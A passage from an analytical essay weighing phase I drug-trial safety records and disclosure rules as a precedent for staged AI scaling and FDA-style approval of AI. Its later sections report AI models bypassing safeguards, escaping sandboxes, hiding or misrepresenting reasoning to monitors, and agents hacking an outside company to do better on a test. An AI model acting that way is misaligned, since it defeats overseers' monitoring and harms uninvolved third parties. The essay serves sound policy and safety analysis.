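The French figures make it entirely plausible that the true rate of serious harm is double the published rate. Rates also differ nearly as much between collections of trials for reasons unrelated to publication. Decullier and colleagues, for example, cite a rate of 0.2% for related severe events among 15,386 participants over two years, twice Pfizer's rate for drug-related serious events, though the definitions may differ. Journal articles alone therefore leave the true rate of serious harm uncertain by a factor of at least two.

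A tenfold error is much less likely. It would require the unpublished trials to injure about 12 people per 1,000 enrolments seriously enough to count. Pfizer's records, which include unpublished trials, are evidence against that, because they give a rate of 1.0 per 1,000, with an upper limit of 1.8. Other companies could have had worse results, and a company with a poor record is less likely to open its files to bioethicists. But their results would have to be far worse than Pfizer's for the average to reach 10 per 1,000.

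Using company files removes only the bias from selective publication. Pfizer's rate still depends on what volunteers told the staff, how the investigators judged it and how long the clinics stayed in touch. Assuming the worst case for the investigators' judgements would roughly double the rate, to 2.1 per 1,000. Nobody looked for injuries that appeared after the last visit, so there is no comparable upper limit for those.

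#### Deaths and disasters

The record of disasters depends much less on publication. The European Medicines Agency's figure of two severe incidents comes from a regulator's count of all phase I trials, including those without a journal article.

Deaths are also harder to hide than symptoms, because they involve a family, outside doctors and often the police or a coroner. But Jan de Hoon's worldwide estimate of 1 death per 500,000 participants is based on only five possibly drug-related deaths in 50 years, so five more that went unnoticed would double the rate. That many could easily have been missed, especially in countries with weak reporting in the 1970s and 1980s, or when someone died at home weeks after a trial. For the true rate to be ten times higher, 45 deaths would have to have been missed, almost one a year, which is hard to believe.

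### What sponsors must disclose in 2026

Regulators see more than the public does, because sponsors must tell them about suspected serious reactions during a trial. Rules on public registration and results matter most to volunteers and to outside researchers, who need a list of all trials to know which results are missing.

Britain made disclosure a legal duty on 28 April 2026. The Health Research Authority's *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* lists what sponsors of drug trials must now do:

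- put the trial on a public register within 90 days of its approval, or before the first participant joins if that comes earlier
- release a summary of what the trial found no more than a year after it ends
- offer participants a version of that summary that they can understand

The last duty could be especially useful in phase I. Volunteers seldom learn which of their symptoms the investigators eventually attributed to the drug, and those who take part in many trials might want to know what happened in the earlier ones before joining another.

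British sponsors have been able to postpone registration for commercial reasons, including in phase I trials. For trials that already had such a deferral and were still running on 28 April 2026, the deferral now lasts until 30 months after the trial ends and covers the results as well as the registration, according to *Clinical trials regulations*, a Health Research Authority blog post on the new law. The sponsors of those trials need not publish anything before late October 2028, and they can apply for more time. Trials that both applied for approval and ended before 28 April 2026 fall outside the new law, according to the Authority's *Registering a clinical trial*, but their sponsors must still meet the ethics committee's conditions on registration.

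In the European Union, sponsors must enter every trial covered by the Clinical Trials Regulation in a central database and submit a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, according to *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*. The database replaced an older European register in January 2023. Phase I trials were exempt from disclosing results under the earlier system, so the new rules will do little to fill earlier gaps in the record.

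Trial results are not always reported, even when the law requires it. Lucassen and colleagues cite earlier studies of European and American registers, which found that results were reported on time for between 49.5% and 77.5% of trials. They add that the summaries in such registers are often incomplete or inconsistent.

Disclosure rules are weakest in the United States. The FDA requires sponsors of many later trials to post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year, but phase I trials do not have to be registered there. A company can therefore test a new drug on healthy Americans, abandon it and publish nothing, and the FDA may be the only body outside the company that has the safety data.

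## What the record supports in an argument for scaling AI in stages

The safety record of phase I trials is a tempting precedent for staged AI scaling, in which developers raise the capability or release of AI systems in steps and must pass safety checks before each one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New drugs are risky.
2. Exposing people to them in stages has kept disasters rare.
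3. Developers can scale AI in stages too.
4. Staged scaling can therefore keep AI disasters rare.

Disasters in phase I trials have been rare, with two in about 3,100 European first-in-human trials. But the second premise is that the stages kept disasters rare, and the evidence for that is thin, because no known study has compared trials with and without dose escalation. If most compounds that reach volunteers are mild, the first premise is weak too, because there was little danger for the stages to contain.

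The third premise requires more than releasing models one after another, which developers already do. Researchers in a phase I trial give each new dose to about six people, then look for harm before anyone takes a higher one. For the argument to work, AI developers would also have to limit the damage at each step and recognise warning signs.

### Proposals for drug-style approval

The main published proposals draw on a different part of drug regulation, the regulator's power to keep a product off the market until its maker has shown it is safe. The phase I safety record supports that power only indirectly, if at all.

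The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts to ask whether FDA-style oversight would suit foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that companies build other products on. It compared them mainly with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category, rather than with drugs. It recommended requiring approval before a model goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. It also warned that the FDA mostly assesses products for narrow uses, so the same approach could miss a general-purpose model's unexpected capabilities.

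*Certified Safe* (2024) takes aircraft certification as its main model. Training runs above a large computing threshold would need a regulator's authorisation. The regulator would also set requirements during training and allow deployment once experiments showed that the model met them. In support, the paper cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This record is much larger than that of phase I trials, but most flights repeat what the same type of aircraft did the day before, so they are weak evidence about untried designs.

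The idea of an FDA-style approval system for AI gained ground in Washington under the Biden administration and came up again in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, called for such a system in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA and that AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after proof of safety, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then appeared to back away from this.

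That exchange appears in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay that argues against approval and blames the FDA's slowness for many deaths. For example, the agency approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. This is a serious objection to staged approval, and it can't be answered with the phase I record, because safety studies count people injured in trials but not patients who die waiting for a drug.

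The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, a memo from a meeting of experts, calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It suggests that FDA-style checks would work best on specific applications, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a foundation model might cause. Researchers cannot list all of a new drug's harms in advance either, as the Rennes trial showed, but they know any harm will appear in the volunteers' bodies, and they are observing those volunteers.

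Others disagree over who should judge safety. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) sees some sense in making developers evaluate a model before they use it to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had met them. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies have already broken their voluntary commitments. American policy had nevertheless been moving towards lighter oversight. In July 2026 the government was close to completing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon settle on a body like FINRA, through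 which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

No federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill published on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. The bill would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

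### What each explanation of the record would mean for AI

If careful escalation kept volunteers safe, the record supports using the same method wherever early steps reveal the harms of later ones. Some AI misbehaviour gives this kind of early warning. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, including cases in which models had bypassed safeguards, tried to evade monitors or escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. They could be early warnings, like dizziness at a low dose of a drug, and OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

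A small first stage cannot protect outsiders if the system can act beyond it. In London and Rennes, the drugs injured only people who had agreed to take them, six in each trial. But in the most severe incident that OpenAI had seen, hundreds of AI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and OpenAI had not released the model the agents were running on.

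Escalation also depends on reliable warning signs. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), another Axios report, sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy human monitors. Volunteers conceal symptoms too, but they cannot hide a fever or a raised liver enzyme. If a model became better at deceiving its monitors as it became more capable, it could look safer at each stage while growing more dangerous, and the staged checks would give developers false confidence.

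If the trials' safety record is due to mild compounds, it supports scaling AI in stages only if most AI systems are also mild. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* nearly claims this in pointing out that AI models have countless safe uses and only some dangerous ones. But the same model can have both kinds of use, so one that is harmless to a million people can still help the next person carry out a cyberattack.

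Past AI systems may well have been mild, but developers are trying to make each one more capable than the last, so earlier systems are a poor guide to how mild later ones will be. Drug development has no such overall direction. A company that tests a blood pressure tablet after an allergy tablet is not working up to a more powerful compound. Drug companies also screen out many toxic compounds in the laboratory and in animals before trials in volunteers begin. AI developers run many tests before release, but the Ada Lovelace Institute judged in 2023 that methods for modelling the risks of foundation models were poor or did not exist.

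Unreported harm weakens the argument less, at least for disasters, because the European count came from a regulator. The true rate of ordinary serious harm is less certain and could be twice the published rate. The record therefore supports the claim that disasters are rare better than it supports the claim that staged exposure leaves people unharmed.

The explanations can all be partly true, which makes the precedent hard to use. The European count is compatible with dose escalation having prevented most disasters, or none. The overall rate therefore gives someone who doubts that staging works for AI little reason to change their mind. Individual trials, such as the one at Bayer in which volunteers tolerated the top dose poorly, are better evidence.

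### Thirty releases and 3,100 trials

AI developers are also a long way from having a comparable record. There are few frontier models (the most capable ones at any time), which makes a disaster rate harder to estimate. *Certified Safe* treats the small number as an advantage, because a regulator would have few models to check.

Suppose AI developers had made 30 frontier releases without a disaster. By the rule of three, the risk per release could still be as high as 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). The same upper limit for European first-in-human trials is 1 in 430, or 0.23%, even though two of those trials ended in disaster. To get their limit that low, AI developers would need almost 1,300 releases without a disaster, which would take almost 130 years at ten releases a year.

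Thirty releases without a disaster could be unsurprising even if each release carried a risk that few people would accept. If each had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through all 30 would be 21% (0.95³⁰). At 2%, it would be 55%.

These figures assume that every release carries the same risk, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last. Suppose the risk has doubled every three releases and the next release, the thirty-first, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Most of the earlier releases would then have been very safe, and the chance of all 30 passing without a disaster would still be about 45%. Yet the next release would be twice as risky as the supposed upper limit. Similarly, the Rennes trial had twelve uneventful dose levels before the fatal one.

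The count also depends on what qualifies as a disaster. The definition used here for drug trials requires a death or a life-threatening injury, so it would exclude the Hugging Face attack. If the attack were counted, one disaster in 30 would give an estimated rate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 17%. But the model responsible was unreleased, so the attack would be included in a count of trained models but not in a count of releases.

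An optimist can reply that drug researchers regularly try what no one has tried before, usually without harming anyone. Buoen and colleagues found an average of five dose levels in the healthy-volunteer trials they reviewed. If Europe's 3,100 first-in-human trials were similar, they included about 15,500 dose steps, most of them to doses of the compound that no human had taken before. Two steps ended in disaster, or about one in 7,750. This is a good argument against the view that novelty alone makes the next step likely to go wrong.

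The phase I record is a weaker answer to someone worried about AI in particular. A dose may be new to people, but animals have usually taken much more of the drug, and under current European rules researchers must fix a maximum exposure before the trial starts. AI developers have no equivalent of animal testing for the next model. The next model may also be more like a new compound than a higher dose, because training can change much more than the strength of a known effect. If so, the better comparison is one disaster in 1,550 first-in-human trials. That rate is still low, but those compounds had passed toxicity tests, so applying it to AI assumes that AI models are about as well screened and as mild.

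### What developers say about staged scaling

By late 2026, senior scientists at two leading AI companies supported some form of staged scaling, but they disagreed about how to measure the steps. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so more capable models generally have a lower loss.

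Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, developers must not let AI systems build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

The loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the figures Kaplan used to show how much this matters. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before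 the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants developers to track not only loss but also a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

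Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who are outside the companies, reach a similar view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think a limit on loss would be good, though worse than other ways of slowing development. They too warn that companies could game it, but they think it would be harder to game than a rule that lets a developer proceed once it has written a convincing argument that its model is safe.

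This disagreement affects how well drug trials serve as a precedent for AI. Drug researchers can be wrong about what a 50 mg dose will do, but they know it is two and a half times a 20 mg dose. If AI developers cannot tell how large their next step is, they cannot deliberately keep it small, and escalation is cautious largely because its steps are small.

Some of the companies' staff doubt the checks between steps are working. Mills's November report, based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some also feared executives would put profit before safety. The report does not show how common these views are, but the sources know about tests that outsiders cannot see.

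OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Drug companies also lose money when they stop a trial. But a regulator and an ethics committee approve the trial's protocol, including its stopping rules, before the first dose, whereas an AI company that sets its own limits can also relax them.

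Staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Fewer people could then misuse them, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since it involved a model that was still internal. Internal use would also hide more evidence from outsiders, who already have little.

### What an AI safety record would need

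The reported incident totals show that AI is far from having a usable safety record. Mills's September report gives tens of thousands of incidents, and hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, at Anthropic and other companies. Those totals are consistent with rates as different as about 2% (20,000 incidents in 900,000 runs) and 45% (90,000 in 200,000). Even those rates would mean little, because some of the incidents happened in real use rather than in tests, and some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave.

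A narrower figure can be much more informative. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs in which it could not complete the task without escaping. The setting is artificial, so the figure does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But readers know what the company counted and in which runs, and other developers could run the same test and compare results.

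A safety record for AI would need at least an agreed definition of a serious incident and a denominator suited to the harm, such as test runs for sandbox escapes, hours of use for everyday failures, or trained models for disasters. Pooled studies of drug trials disagree about rates even with a common definition. Without a shared definition, an AI developer could appear safer than its rivals by calling fewer incidents serious.

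Reporting would also have to be compulsory, or the most careful companies would report the most incidents and look the most dangerous. The AI Now Institute praises the FDA for making companies produce information, and points to its database of adverse incidents as a lesson for AI. But American disclosure rules for phase I trials are weak, so their example is partly a warning. AI regulators would do better to copy the reporting rules for drugs already on sale than those for the earliest trials.

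Voluntary schemes can still be useful while they last. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have about as much access as its own risk teams and would report incidents. That could reduce reliance on a developer's own judgement of what went wrong. Europe's phase I clinics once had a voluntary scheme too, but they kept the figures confidential, so outsiders learned little from it.

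Some governments have made incident reporting a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They think California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

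As passed in 2025, the California law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, as signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These reports should give regulators a count of incidents, but to calculate a rate, regulators will also need to know how many models, test runs or hours of use the count covers.

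The definitions may also be too narrow to give early warning. Under the California law as passed, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke out of its sandbox and hurt nobody. Phase I researchers rely on mild symptoms as a warning, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2023 that AI developers disclose near misses as well as incidents.
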